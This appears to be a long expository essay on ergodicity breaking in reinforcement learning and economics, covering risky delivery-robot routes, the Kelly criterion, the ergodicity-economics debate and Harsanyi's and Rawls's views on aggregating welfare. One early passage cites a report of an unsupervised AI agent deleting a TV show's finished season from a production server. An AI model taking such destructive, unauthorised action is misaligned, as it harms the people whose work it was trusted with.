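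The average can also fail to describe a single trajectory when rewards accumulate without compounding. *A recipe for irreproducible results*, a 2017 paper on ergodicity breaking, considers Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Its expected position is always zero, but the time average of one walk never settles. The position error of a robot that navigates without landmarks can behave roughly this way. Errors to the left and right cancel across a large fleet, so the average error is close to zero even when most of the robots are lost.

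Absorbing states can also break ergodicity. They break strong ergodicity if the agent earned anything before reaching them, and asymptotic ergodicity if some trajectories never reach them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an AI agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season. Such a deletion leads to an absorbing state only if no one kept a backup.

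Conversations can enter states that are hard, but not impossible, to leave. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) tested 15 language models on six kinds of task. Performance fell by 39% on average when simulated users revealed a task over several turns instead of all at once, and models that went wrong generally did not recover. But models can often correct an error once someone tells them where it is, according to research reviewed in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026). *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes repetition loops that become harder for a model to escape the longer they last.

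The averages also disagree when the environment has separate regions and the agent cannot move between them. Baumann and colleagues imagine a company that may send its delivery robot to either a small town or a big city. Suppose one driving policy earns 100 points a trip in the town and 10 in the city, another earns 10 in the town and 100 in the city, and a third earns 60 in both. With even odds of either location, the expected rewards are 55, 55 and 60. The third policy has the highest expected reward, even though it is second best in both places. A robot that could tell where it was would earn 100 by using the best policy for that place.

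Finally, the environment may change, in which case a policy's past average may not describe any future run. For example, when several delivery companies train robots in the same streets, every robot that learns a better route changes the traffic for the others, so the same policy earns different rewards from one month to the next. Baumann and colleagues add that a fixed environment can appear to change if it is too complex for the agent to model.

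### Whether a longer horizon helps

Baumann and colleagues introduce non-ergodicity with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90 points, but it leads through a crowd, and each trip carries a 1% risk that someone will wreck the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points.

On a single trip the direct route is better on average, with an expected reward of 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. To complete the $k$th delivery, though, the robot has to survive $k$ trips. Its expected total from $n$ trips is therefore

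$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 90\times 0.99^k = 8910\,(1-0.99^n),$$

compared with $80n$ on the safe route.

| Number of trips | Expected total, direct route | Total, safe route | Chance of surviving the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1 | 80 | 99% |
| 22 | 1,768 | 1,760 | 80% |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 79% |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 | 37% |

For equal numbers of trips, the safe route has the higher expected total from 23 trips onwards. But a direct trip takes half as long, so a robot has time for $T/10$ direct trips or $T/20$ safe ones over $T$ steps, and the safe route's expected total does not become higher until about 1,900 steps. That is enough time for 190 direct trips, with an expected total of 7,590, or 95 safe trips, which earn 7,600. About 85% of the robots on the direct route do not survive that long.

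If we compare medians instead, the safe route is better from 77 trips in the first comparison and from about 1,540 steps in the second. Choosing by expected value is therefore more cautious than choosing by the median when the number of trips is equal, and less cautious when the time is equal.

The mistake here comes from looking only one trip ahead. A designer who maximises the expected total over a long enough horizon will choose the safe route without giving up expected value. Discounting can reverse that choice. If the robot receives its points on arrival and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the direct route is worth about 770 and the safe route about 359. The safe route is worth more only if the discount factor is above roughly 0.9992.

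In the coin toss, a longer horizon does not help, because the full stake maximises expected wealth over any number of rounds. The two cases differ in how quickly successful runs become rare compared with how quickly their rewards grow. The share of surviving robots falls by 1% a trip, while each survivor still earns 90. In the coin toss, players who get five heads in every seven tosses become about 9% rarer each round, but also about 15% richer. Since 0.91 × 1.15 is about 1.05, these few players are enough to keep the mean growing by 5% a round.

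When gains compound, a risk of ruin has the same effect as the coin toss. Suppose a direct trip multiplied the robot's balance by 1.03, a safe trip multiplied it by 1.01, and destruction wiped it out. The expected balance would grow by 1.97% per trip on the direct route and 1% on the safe one. The direct route would therefore have the higher expected balance over any number of trips, even though every robot that kept taking it would eventually lose everything.

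A designer can work out the best policy for several horizons. If the policy becomes safer as the horizon grows, a longer horizon and a higher discount factor may be enough. If it stays just as risky, the designer has to decide whether expected value is the right criterion.

Average-reward reinforcement learning takes the horizon to infinity. It maximises the expected reward per step,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k\right].$$

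This works for the original delivery robot, which averages 0 points a step on the direct route and 4 on the safe one. It fails in the coin toss because it takes the expectation before the limit. The expected gain per round at the full stake is $100\,(1.05^T-1)/T$, which grows without bound as $T$ increases, while the average gain along almost every trajectory goes to zero.

Average reward can also hide large differences between trajectories. A policy with an even chance of earning 10 points a step forever or nothing forever averages 5, so it ranks above a policy that always earns 4. Average reward is also unaffected by anything that happens before a trajectory enters its recurrent class. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that a finite loss becomes negligible over an infinite horizon. A robot that injured someone in its first week and then worked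 perfectly would therefore score the same as one that never injured anybody.

### How many runs it takes to see the mean

Most designers cannot calculate an expected value exactly, so they estimate it from simulated runs. If rewards compound, the estimate can depend heavily on the number of runs. Baumann and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an agent that chose its own stakes in the coin toss. Over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds each, the agent's mean final wealth was 115 and its median was 0.00025. Over a million runs, the same policy had a mean of about 48,010. An agent trained on log wealth had a mean of 15,883 over 100 runs, so the two policies would rank differently in a 100-run test than in a million-run test.

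A result about importance sampling shows how many runs are necessary. Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution using samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under conditions that often hold, the number of samples must be roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

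Their result applies to the coin toss because of how wealth relates to the mean. At the full stake, a head multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 while the mean grows by a factor of 1.05. The player's wealth relative to the mean therefore rises by a factor of 1.5/1.05 = 10/7. A tail changes it by a factor of 0.6/1.05 = 4/7. These are exactly the factors by which heads and tails become more or less likely if we replace the fair coin with one that lands heads 5/7 of the time, or about 71%. Estimating the mean from fair tosses is thus equivalent to estimating an average for the biased coin. The divergence per round is

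$$H = \tfrac{5}{7}\ln\tfrac{10}{7} + \tfrac{2}{7}\ln\tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.0949,$$

and the number of runs needed for $N$ rounds is about $e^{0.0949N}$. That comes to about 13,000 runs for 100 rounds and about 1.6 × 10⁴¹ for 1,000 rounds. These figures are only rough, and the first is on the low side. In 13,000 runs of 100 rounds, there is only about a one-in-five chance that any player gets 71 heads or more.

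Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, studied the same effect in a continuous version of the game. Expected wealth grew by 5% per unit of time, while typical wealth shrank by 5%. They proved that the average over any fixed number of runs eventually follows the typical decline. In their simulations, the average of 10 runs had usually moved well away from the expected value after about 18 units of time. Averaging 1,000 runs, a hundred times as many, only doubled that time to about 36 units.

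If the odds are known, a designer can simulate rare paths more often than they would occur and then correct for the extra frequency. In the coin toss, a single run with the 5/7 coin, corrected in this way, gives the exact mean. This is harder to do for complex systems. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) develop such methods for rare events and warn that favouring the wrong paths can give worse results than ordinary simulation.

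### Practical checks

A designer can start by comparing the mean with the median and other percentiles at several run lengths. If the gap between the mean and median widens as runs get longer, as it does in the compounding coin toss, the mean is a poor guide to a typical run. But the median may not reflect rare ruin. After 20 direct trips, the median delivery robot has earned the full 1,800 points, even though 18% of the robots have been lost.

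Varying the number of runs separately from their length also helps. If the mean keeps jumping as new runs come in, a few exceptional runs probably dominate it. The usual standard error is an unreliable warning sign because it comes from the same sample, and will look small if that sample has missed the exceptional runs. In an example similar to the coin toss, Chatterjee and Diaconis found that it stayed fairly small in samples of up to a million even though the estimate was wrong. They suggest measuring the largest single run's share of the total, averaged over repeated simulations, and trusting the mean only if this share is below a threshold such as 1%. They also give a counterexample in which one very rare outcome carries half the weight and all the others look alike, so a sample that misses the rare outcome shows no sign of a problem.

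Finding unrecoverable states takes a separate search. A designer can use an agent's logs to draw an arrow from each state to every state that followed it, then look for groups of states with arrows leading in but none leading out. Song and colleagues recorded such transitions in their word game. In 20,000 attempts per model, GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five. This kind of map includes only the transitions the agent happened to make. A delivery robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 direct trips, so a tester who watched one robot make 100 trips could easily conclude that the route was safe. It takes about 300 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing the robot destroyed.

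A computer can quickly check whether one policy has a single recurrent class. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) cites a proof that deciding whether all policies in a given problem have this property is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem. There is a fast test for a weaker condition, under which the best achievable long-run average is the same from every starting state.

Pooling different systems can also make a constant risk appear to change over time. Suppose half the robots in a fleet are fragile and each has a 2% chance of being destroyed on any trip, while the other half have no risk. On the first trip, the fleet's loss rate is 1%. After 100 trips, only about 13% of the fragile robots remain, and the loss rate is about 0.2%. Each robot's risk has stayed the same, but the falling loss rate could be mistaken for robots getting safer with experience.

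This effect is central to a debate about AI agents. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents might fail at a constant rate per minute of task length, where length is the time a human would need. Each agent would then have a half-life, like the delivery robot's half-life of about 69 trips. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later view that the failure rate probably declines during a task, and argues that pooled success rates cannot show this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pooled success curve even if the failure rate within each task were constant.

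No single accepted number measures how non-ergodic a reward process is, and Baumann and colleagues list finding one as an open problem. Physicists have candidates, such as the "ergodicity breaking parameter" used in *Absolute area under a scaled Brownian motion with resetting* (2026), which is based on how much time averages vary between runs. In its usual form, it is the variance of the time averages divided by the square of their mean. For the warehouse robot that returns from repair, it falls to zero as runs get longer. For the delivery robot on the direct route, it approaches about 1, so it detects a problem that the asymptotic definition misses. It grows exponentially in the coin toss, but estimating it from simulations requires the same rare runs that are missing from the estimate of the mean. The result also depends on whether the designer measures wealth or its logarithm.

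## Deciding whether long-run growth should replace expected value

When rewards compound and almost every individual outcome is far from the mean, a designer needs something other than the mean to maximise. The natural candidate is the long-run growth rate, which some gamblers and investors have used since the 1950s. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but economists have argued since the 1970s about whether it gives anyone a reason to maximise growth, and physicists have recently joined the argument.

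### Kelly's stake

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The wire is noisy, so the results he receives are sometimes wrong. The gambler can bet on each game at even money and must decide how much of his money to stake.

Suppose the wire is right 60% of the time and bets pay even money. Each dollar staked then has an expected gain of 20 cents, so a gambler who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything on every game. His chance of having any money left after ten games is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Kelly proposed maximising the growth rate instead. The best share of his money to stake is then the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, here 20%, and his money grows by about 2% a game. Kelly also showed that the best growth rate, measured in doublings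 per game, equals the rate at which the wire carries information.

The same method gives the best stake in the coin toss. A player who stakes a fraction $\alpha$ of current wealth multiplies it by $1+0.5\alpha$ after a head and by $1-0.4\alpha$ after a tail. With $h$ heads in $T$ rounds, final wealth is

$$W_T = 100\,(1+0.5\alpha)^{h}\,(1-0.4\alpha)^{T-h}.$$

As $T$ grows, the share of heads approaches one half, so the growth rate approaches

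$$g(\alpha)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5\alpha)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4\alpha).$$

This is highest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{0.5}{1+0.5\alpha}=\frac{0.4}{1-0.4\alpha}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha=0.25.$$

At a stake of 25%, one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so typical wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. After 100 rounds the median player has about 186. At a stake of 50%, a head and a tail cancel (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and anyone who stakes more loses money in the long run.

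In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman proved a result for a wide class of favourable games. If one gambler maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and another follows a substantially different strategy, the first gambler's wealth divided by the second's grows without limit, with probability one. He also proved that, for very large targets, no strategy has a meaningfully shorter expected time to reach the target. But this long-run advantage can take many rounds to appear. After 100 rounds of the coin toss, a player who stakes 25% has a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who never bets, and after 1,000 rounds the chance is 96%.

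### A theory of single choices

Economists had given up maximising expected money long before Kelly. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested that people value the square root of their wealth, and ten years later Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm. On either scale, an extra 100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Expected utility theory generalises these proposals by giving each person a utility function $U$. The person chooses the option with the highest value of $\sum_j p_j\,U(x_j)$, where $p_j$ is the probability of ending up with wealth $x_j$.

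The modern justification for maximizing expected utility is the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose four axioms Bowling and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. The axioms concern a person's preferences between lotteries, each of which may take place only once. For example, if having 36 has a utility of 0 and having 225 has a utility of 1, we can ask someone what chance of 225, with 36 as the alternative, would be exactly as good as keeping 100 for certain. An answer of 56% means that the utility of 100 is 0.56, which matches a logarithmic utility function. A person who cares only about expected money will answer 34%. Either answer describes an attitude to one imaginary gamble, which doesn't have to be repeated or shared among many people, and nobody has to end up with a utility of 0.56.

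Different utility functions lead to different stakes in the coin toss:

| Utility of wealth $x$ | Best stake | Growth of mean wealth per round | Growth of typical wealth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 100% | 5% | −5.1% |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 50% | 2.5% | 0% |
| $\ln x$ | 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% |
| $-1/x$ | about 12.5% | 0.62% | 0.47% |

Kelly's stake is thus the one someone with logarithmic utility would choose. Under expected utility theory, all four players can be rational, and their utility functions depend on their tastes.

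### Growth as the definition of rationality

Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, thinks the choice between long-run growth and expected value has little to do with taste. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he argues that economists adopted expected value, a seventeenth-century concept, without asking whether it describes what happens to a person over time. He and his collaborators call their alternative ergodicity economics. Peters and Gell-Mann propose to define rationality as maximising the time-average growth of wealth.

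Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, give the definition in its most general form. A person should prefer one wealth process to another if, after a long enough time, it leads to greater wealth with probability arbitrarily close to one. To turn this into a number, they look for an "ergodicity transformation", an increasing function $v$ of wealth whose changes are independent and have the same distribution in every period. The average change in $v$ over time then equals its expected change.

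The transformation depends on how wealth changes. If a gamble adds fixed amounts, the changes in wealth already have the right properties, so $v(x)=x$ and the person should maximise expected wealth. If a gamble multiplies wealth, as the coin toss does, the changes in the logarithm of wealth have these properties instead, so $v(x)=\ln x$. Under compounding, the growth maximiser and the person with logarithmic utility therefore always choose alike, but for different reasons. The growth maximiser uses the logarithm because the bets compound, and will switch to a linear function when they stop compounding.

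Peters and Adamou extend the match to other continuous processes. If $b(x)$ is the size of random fluctuations at wealth $x$, the slope of $v$ must be proportional to $1/b(x)$. Fluctuations that grow with the square root of wealth lead to Cramer's function. If fluctuations shrink as wealth grows, $v$ curves upwards, and behaviour that an economist would call risk-seeking yields the fastest growth.

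Some processes have no such transformation. The average drift of wealth, $a(x)$, must satisfy

$$a(x)=b(x)\left(c+\tfrac12 b'(x)\right)$$

for some constant $c$. For someone who invests all their wealth, drift and fluctuations are both proportional to $x$, and the condition holds. Add a fixed wage and the drift becomes $w+\mu x$, which is not proportional to $x$, so the condition fails. Plenty of people earn a wage and invest their savings.

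Peters and Adamou also make the stronger claim that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". They argue that these maximisers are certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function matches the dynamics. This is true of the player who stakes everything on each toss, but not of the cautious player in the table's last row, whose typical wealth and utility both rise, though more slowly than they could.

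### Whether a long horizon makes growth the right goal

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against the growth rule in the 1970s. He accepted that the growth maximiser almost certainly ends up ahead, but denied that this gives everyone a reason to copy the strategy.

For the player with square-root utility, for example, the best stake is 50% whether the game lasts one round or a million. Against a Kelly player betting on the same tosses, the square-root player has a 69% chance of being behind after 100 rounds and a 96% chance after 1,000. Yet the expected square root of wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 10, is about 18.6 at a stake of 50% and 15.9 at Kelly's stake of 25%, and the gap widens with every round. The runs in which the square-root player wins become rarer, but the winnings in those runs grow fast enough to make up for it. Someone who values wealth by its square root would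 therefore be making a mistake, by their own standards, if they switched to Kelly's stake because the game was long.

Samuelson and Robert Merton warned in 1974 against using the law of large numbers to replace a person's own utility function with the logarithm. In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), the economist Alexis Akira Toda quotes the warning and complains that Peters cited their paper as if it supported him.

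Peters and Adamou argue that utility is the wrong place to start. They object that an expected square root averages over imagined worlds, only one of which will happen, whereas a player who waits long enough will almost surely have more money by following the growth rule. But their criterion takes the limit first and ignores how much richer or poorer the player is in the cases where the growth rule hasn't put the player ahead, and Samuelson's player cares about those cases. Both sides already accept Breiman's theorem, so citing it doesn't settle the disagreement.

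A related dispute concerns how much uncertainty the growth rule faces. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification, and argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. According to their opponents, they also hold that ergodicity economics applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in their *Reply*, call this a misunderstanding and say that uncertainty is large wherever the model operates. Ford and Kay maintained their criticism in a *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*.

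Part of the difficulty is that as the horizon $T$ grows, the spread of growth rates narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, while the spread of log wealth widens in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. After 100 rounds at Kelly's stake, about four in five players have between 49 and 710. So Hulme and colleagues are right that the player faces a great deal of uncertainty. But the growth rule ranks options by their long-run growth rate, which has none of that uncertainty left in it, so someone could still object to the spread.

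### When the higher growth rate is worse

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions and makes no assumption about how anything develops over time. Whenever people weigh a risk, they imagine outcomes that never happen, which doesn't require believing in parallel worlds. Doctor and colleagues add that Peters's own method requires ergodicity, because it works only if the time average of the growth rate equals its ensemble average. Peters and Adamou list this among their conditions.

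They also offer an example in which following the growth rule leads to a terrible choice. A person with $10,000 must choose one of two processes, which then runs for three rounds.

- Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, with certainty. After three rounds the person has a thousandth of a cent.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999. With probability 0.0001, it multiplies wealth by $10^{-200{,}000}$. After three rounds the person has $10 million with a probability of about 99.97%, and otherwise practically nothing.

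In powers of ten, wealth changes by −3 a round under A. Under B the average change is

$$0.9999\times 1+0.0001\times(-200{,}000)\approx -19.$$

A therefore has the higher growth rate, even though it ruins everybody while B makes nearly everybody rich. Doctor and colleagues note that similar examples exist for any starting wealth and any finite number of rounds.

Under B, the chance of having avoided disaster falls to one half after about 6,900 rounds, and a player who continues forever will do worse than under A. A defender of the growth rule can therefore object that three rounds are not the long run, but the long-run result doesn't help someone who has only three rounds. The example also counts against logarithmic utility, which ranks A and B in the same order as the growth rule. It does so because the logarithm gives the difference between a cent and a thousandth of a cent the same weight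 as the difference between $10,000 and $10 million.

The problem becomes worse if wealth can reach zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Suppose the delivery robot's balance compounds and destruction reduces it to zero. A route with a 1% risk of destruction and a route with a one-in-a-billion risk then have the same growth rate, minus infinity, so the designer can't use the rule to choose between them.

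Peters responded in *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). Peters and Adamou later focused on why an individual should care about an average over possible worlds when only one of those worlds will exist. Doctor and colleagues would answer that anyone who violates the axioms has inconsistent preferences. Growth maximisation can have axioms too, and Lawson's *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022) sets out which ones a person's preferences must satisfy. Wanting the highest growth rate is then a preference that some people may not have.

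The essay *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* uses poker to argue that people don't always want the fastest growth. A professional may well want it, but people at a friendly game often play for other reasons. The essay also objects that maximizing long-run growth turns a decision about one toss into a decision about an endless series of tosses. Peters and Gell-Mann had already argued that almost every gamble affects what a person can do afterwards, since someone who has lost their house can't bet it again. They concede that their methods are not for a player who tosses a coin once and then dies.

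### Spending the money

Toda's main complaint is that the theory has few testable implications. He begins with a problem that both theories can solve, in which an investor divides wealth between shares and a safe asset and cares only about final wealth. If shares have an expected return of $\mu$ and a volatility of $\sigma$, and the safe asset pays $r$, the growth rule and expected utility theory recommend these shares of wealth:

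$$\theta_{\text{growth}}=\frac{\mu-r}{\sigma^2},\qquad \theta_{\text{utility}}=\frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\sigma^2}.$$

$\gamma$ measures the investor's aversion to risk, and $\gamma=1$ corresponds to logarithmic utility. If shares have an expected return 5 percentage points above the safe rate and a volatility of 20%, an investor following the growth rule would borrow to put 125% of their wealth into shares. An investor with $\gamma=2$ would put in 62.5%, and one with $\gamma=5$ only 25%.

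Toda then has the investor live through three periods: youth, middle age and retirement. The investor earns an income in each period and must decide how much to spend and how to invest. An economist can solve this problem by writing down a utility function for spending, but it is not obvious how to apply the growth rule, because any spending reduces wealth. Doctor and colleagues raise the same objection, pointing out that people want to avoid large temporary falls in income and to spend more while raising children.

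Peters and Adamou have a good answer to the objection about testability. The dynamics determine the transformation before anyone observes a choice, so the model would be wrong if people faced different dynamics and didn't change their behaviour. Toda counts the investment problem as a testable implication, even though his title includes the word "pseudoscience". The objection about spending is harder to answer, because people in Peters and Adamou's model only accumulate wealth. An AI system managing a family's savings would face this problem immediately, since the family also has to live on the money.

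### How people bet

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) reports a Copenhagen experiment that tested whether people change their attitude to risk when gains start to compound. Eighteen volunteers each received 1,000 kroner (about $155) on each of two days. They first watched abstract images that each had a fixed effect on their money. On one day the images added or subtracted fixed amounts, and on the other they multiplied wealth by fixed factors. The volunteers then chose between two gambles 312 times a day, each gamble being a fair coin toss between two images.

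The researchers summarised each person's choices with a risk-aversion parameter, which is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility, so the growth rule predicts a rise of exactly 1 on the compounding day. The average rise was 1.001, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17, and everyone's parameter went up. A simpler comparison fit the growth rule less well. In the 25 choices a day for which the two utility functions favoured different options, volunteers picked the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the compounding day, as predicted. On the other day they picked it 49% of the time, although the growth rule predicts a preference for the linear option.

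Doctor and colleagues criticised the design after seeing an early version. The volunteers never saw the results of their gambles. At the end of each day, the researchers applied only ten of the gambles, drawn at random, and limited the payout. Expected utility theory should therefore apply to the final payment, but Meder and colleagues had applied it to each choice separately. Doctor and colleagues also pointed out that compound growth is harder to work out. People dislike unclear odds and complicated calculations, which could make them more cautious on the compounding day whatever their utility function.

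Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the experiment with changes that address several of these points. They preregistered their analysis. Participants could see their wealth throughout, each of their 160 choices per session changed it immediately, and the real payment was proportional to final wealth.

| | Growth rule predicts | Meder and colleagues, 18 people | Skjold and colleagues, 58 people |
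|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, fixed amounts | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Risk aversion, compounding | 1 | 1.15 | 1.06 |

All 58 participants became more risk-averse when the bets compounded. People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. Individual risk preferences therefore mattered too, but in this experiment they mattered much less than whether the bets compounded.

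Skjold and colleagues compared the growth rule with a version of expected utility theory in which each person has one fixed utility function of the money in the game. Few economists would be surprised to see that version fail. Doctor and colleagues note that experiments have contradicted expected utility theory for decades, and that many economists now use alternatives such as prospect theory. Peters is also an author of the Skjold study. Even so, the growth rule predicted two numbers in advance and both were close to the results, so the theory does have testable implications.

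Time pressure may be part of the explanation. Participants in Skjold and colleagues' experiment had 2.2 seconds for each choice. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) asked people which gambles they would choose, with and without a time limit. According to Skjold and colleagues' summary, people became more risk-averse under compounding only when they had to hurry. An earlier presentation by Vanhoyweghen, Macharis and Ginis (2021), *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity*, reported that the effect was larger for bets with a positive expected value. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that intuition favours long-run growth and that deliberation can lead people astray. An equally natural reading is that people with time to think sometimes decide they want something other than long-run growth.

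Skjold and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey let people choose their own stakes in a compounding game. The average stake was about 15% of wealth, close to the growth-maximising 20%, but stakes varied widely between people and from one bet to the next by the same person. These experiments weaken the objection that only a physicist would want to follow the growth rule, though they can't show what anyone should maximise.

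### When somebody receives the average

In a 2011 paper that Doctor and colleagues quote, Peters says an ensemble average is physically meaningful only if the participants eventually share their resources or if the average matches what a single participant experiences over time.

A few players are enough for sharing to help. At the full stake in the coin toss, two players who pool their wealth after every round typically lose about 0.2% a round, three gain 1.6%, and ten gain 4.0%, which is close to the full 5%. But the players must toss separate coins and keep sharing after every round. If one toss decides the result for all of them, pooling changes nothing. A company whose robots break down independently can meet both conditions, but a chatbot's users don't share their gains.

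The other case requires an ergodic quantity and enough time. Peters and Adamou say the process must be observed for much longer than its starting point continues to affect it. The warehouse robot meets this condition over years of work, but may not if it is hired for only a day.

Doctor and colleagues would reject "only", because they think an expected utility can rank options even if nobody ever receives it. A designer who agrees with them can still use Peters's conditions to tell when expected reward describes what a real person or company will get, and when it needs a separate justification.

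### What remains for the designer

Ergodicity economists and expected utility theorists agree that maximising expected money is bad advice for a person who stakes everything they own on compounding bets. They also agree that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth gives the fastest long-run growth in such bets, and that a growth maximiser and a person with logarithmic utility will choose the same stake. Their practical disagreement is narrower than their hostility suggests. If an AI agent trades with one person's savings and has to reinvest the proceeds, ergodicity economists would have it maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, while expected utility theorists would have it ask how cautious the person is. A cautious client might prefer to stake 12.5% on the coin toss rather than Kelly's 25%, and Samuelson would have accepted that choice.

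The designer first has to establish whether anything compounds. The warehouse robot's points add up, so maximizing their long-run growth already means maximizing expected reward. For a chatbot, it's unclear what corresponds to wealth. A user's skills or debts may compound, but a reward model's score for one reply doesn't become the stake for the next. Taking the logarithm of that score, if it is positive, would make the chatbot more cautious about low scores, which might be a good idea, but ergodicity doesn't justify it. The designer also can't use one user's growth rate to decide how to weigh that user's losses against another user's gains.

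If something does compound, the designer still has to choose a horizon, decide how to treat outcomes at or near zero, and allow for errors in the estimated odds, which can undo the whole benefit. Suppose an agent in the coin toss believes that heads come up 56% of the time when the coin is fair. Kelly's formula then gives a stake of 52%, just above the level at which typical wealth begins to shrink. Many gamblers and investors who use the formula stake only half of what it recommends, which here would be 26%, almost exactly the right amount for a fair coin. If the 56% estimate had been correct, halving the stake would have reduced the agent's growth rate by about a quarter.

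## Deciding how to weigh a harmed minority against everyone else

A designer who has settled how to trade one user's losses against the same user's later gains still needs a rule for trades between users. A person who gives up an evening to study for an exam later gets the benefit, but if a chatbot helps 99 users and ruins the hundredth, nobody receives the net gain. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls raised this objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise people's total or average welfare. He argued that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person balancing losses against gains.

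### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The best-known mathematical argument for adding up welfare across people comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- So do the preferences of an observer who judges what is best for society.
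- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers the first option and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

Harsanyi proved that the observer must then value any lottery $p$ by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

$$W(p)=a_1U_1(p)+a_2U_2(p)+\cdots+a_nU_n(p)+b,$$

in which every weight $a_i$ is positive. The idea behind the proof is simple. By the Pareto principle, social value can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between its two original values, and the second assumption puts the social value halfway too. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this for every pair of lotteries.

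Other rules break at least one assumption. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets a utility of 10 and which gets 0. Each has an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed 5. But an observer who cares only about whoever ends up worse off values the toss at 0, because someone always gets 0.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Utility has no natural unit, so we can multiply one person's utilities by 10 and divide that person's weight by 10 without changing the weighted sum. Harsanyi later chose units that made the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that none of the assumptions justifies this choice. He had already given a different argument for equal weights in 1953. He imagined someone with the same chance of becoming each member of society, with that member's circumstances and tastes. Anyone who maximises expected utility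 in that position will choose the society with the highest average utility.

The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether the sum of people's utilities has anything to do with welfare. If a utility function represents someone's choices between lotteries, its cube ranks every lottery in the same order, and the choices alone don't show which of the two measures how well the person's life is going. Rawls complained that such functions mainly reflect attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that people's gambles reveal what matters to them, so someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must attach at least 1,000 times as much importance to the $1,000 as to the $5. Mongin and Pivato hold that the axioms don't make utility a measure of welfare, but that further assumptions might.

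The Pareto principle also causes trouble when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose two people consider a bet that gives the winner 10 and costs the loser 20, and each is 80% sure of winning. Both want the bet, although together they are certain to lose 10. Mongin and Pivato call such agreement "spurious unanimity". A designer could face it if all users welcome a risky feature because each expects the harm to fall on someone else.

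### Rawls and the worst-off

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, wealth or position. He argued that they would accept inequalities only if these improved the prospects of the worst-off group. He compared this reasoning to the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. Rawls thought maximin was a bad rule for most decisions, but that it suits those in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and would face intolerable outcomes under the alternatives.

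Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational even behind the veil. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so a person following maximin would take the bad job, however small the risk. They would be behaving as if the worst outcome were nearly certain.

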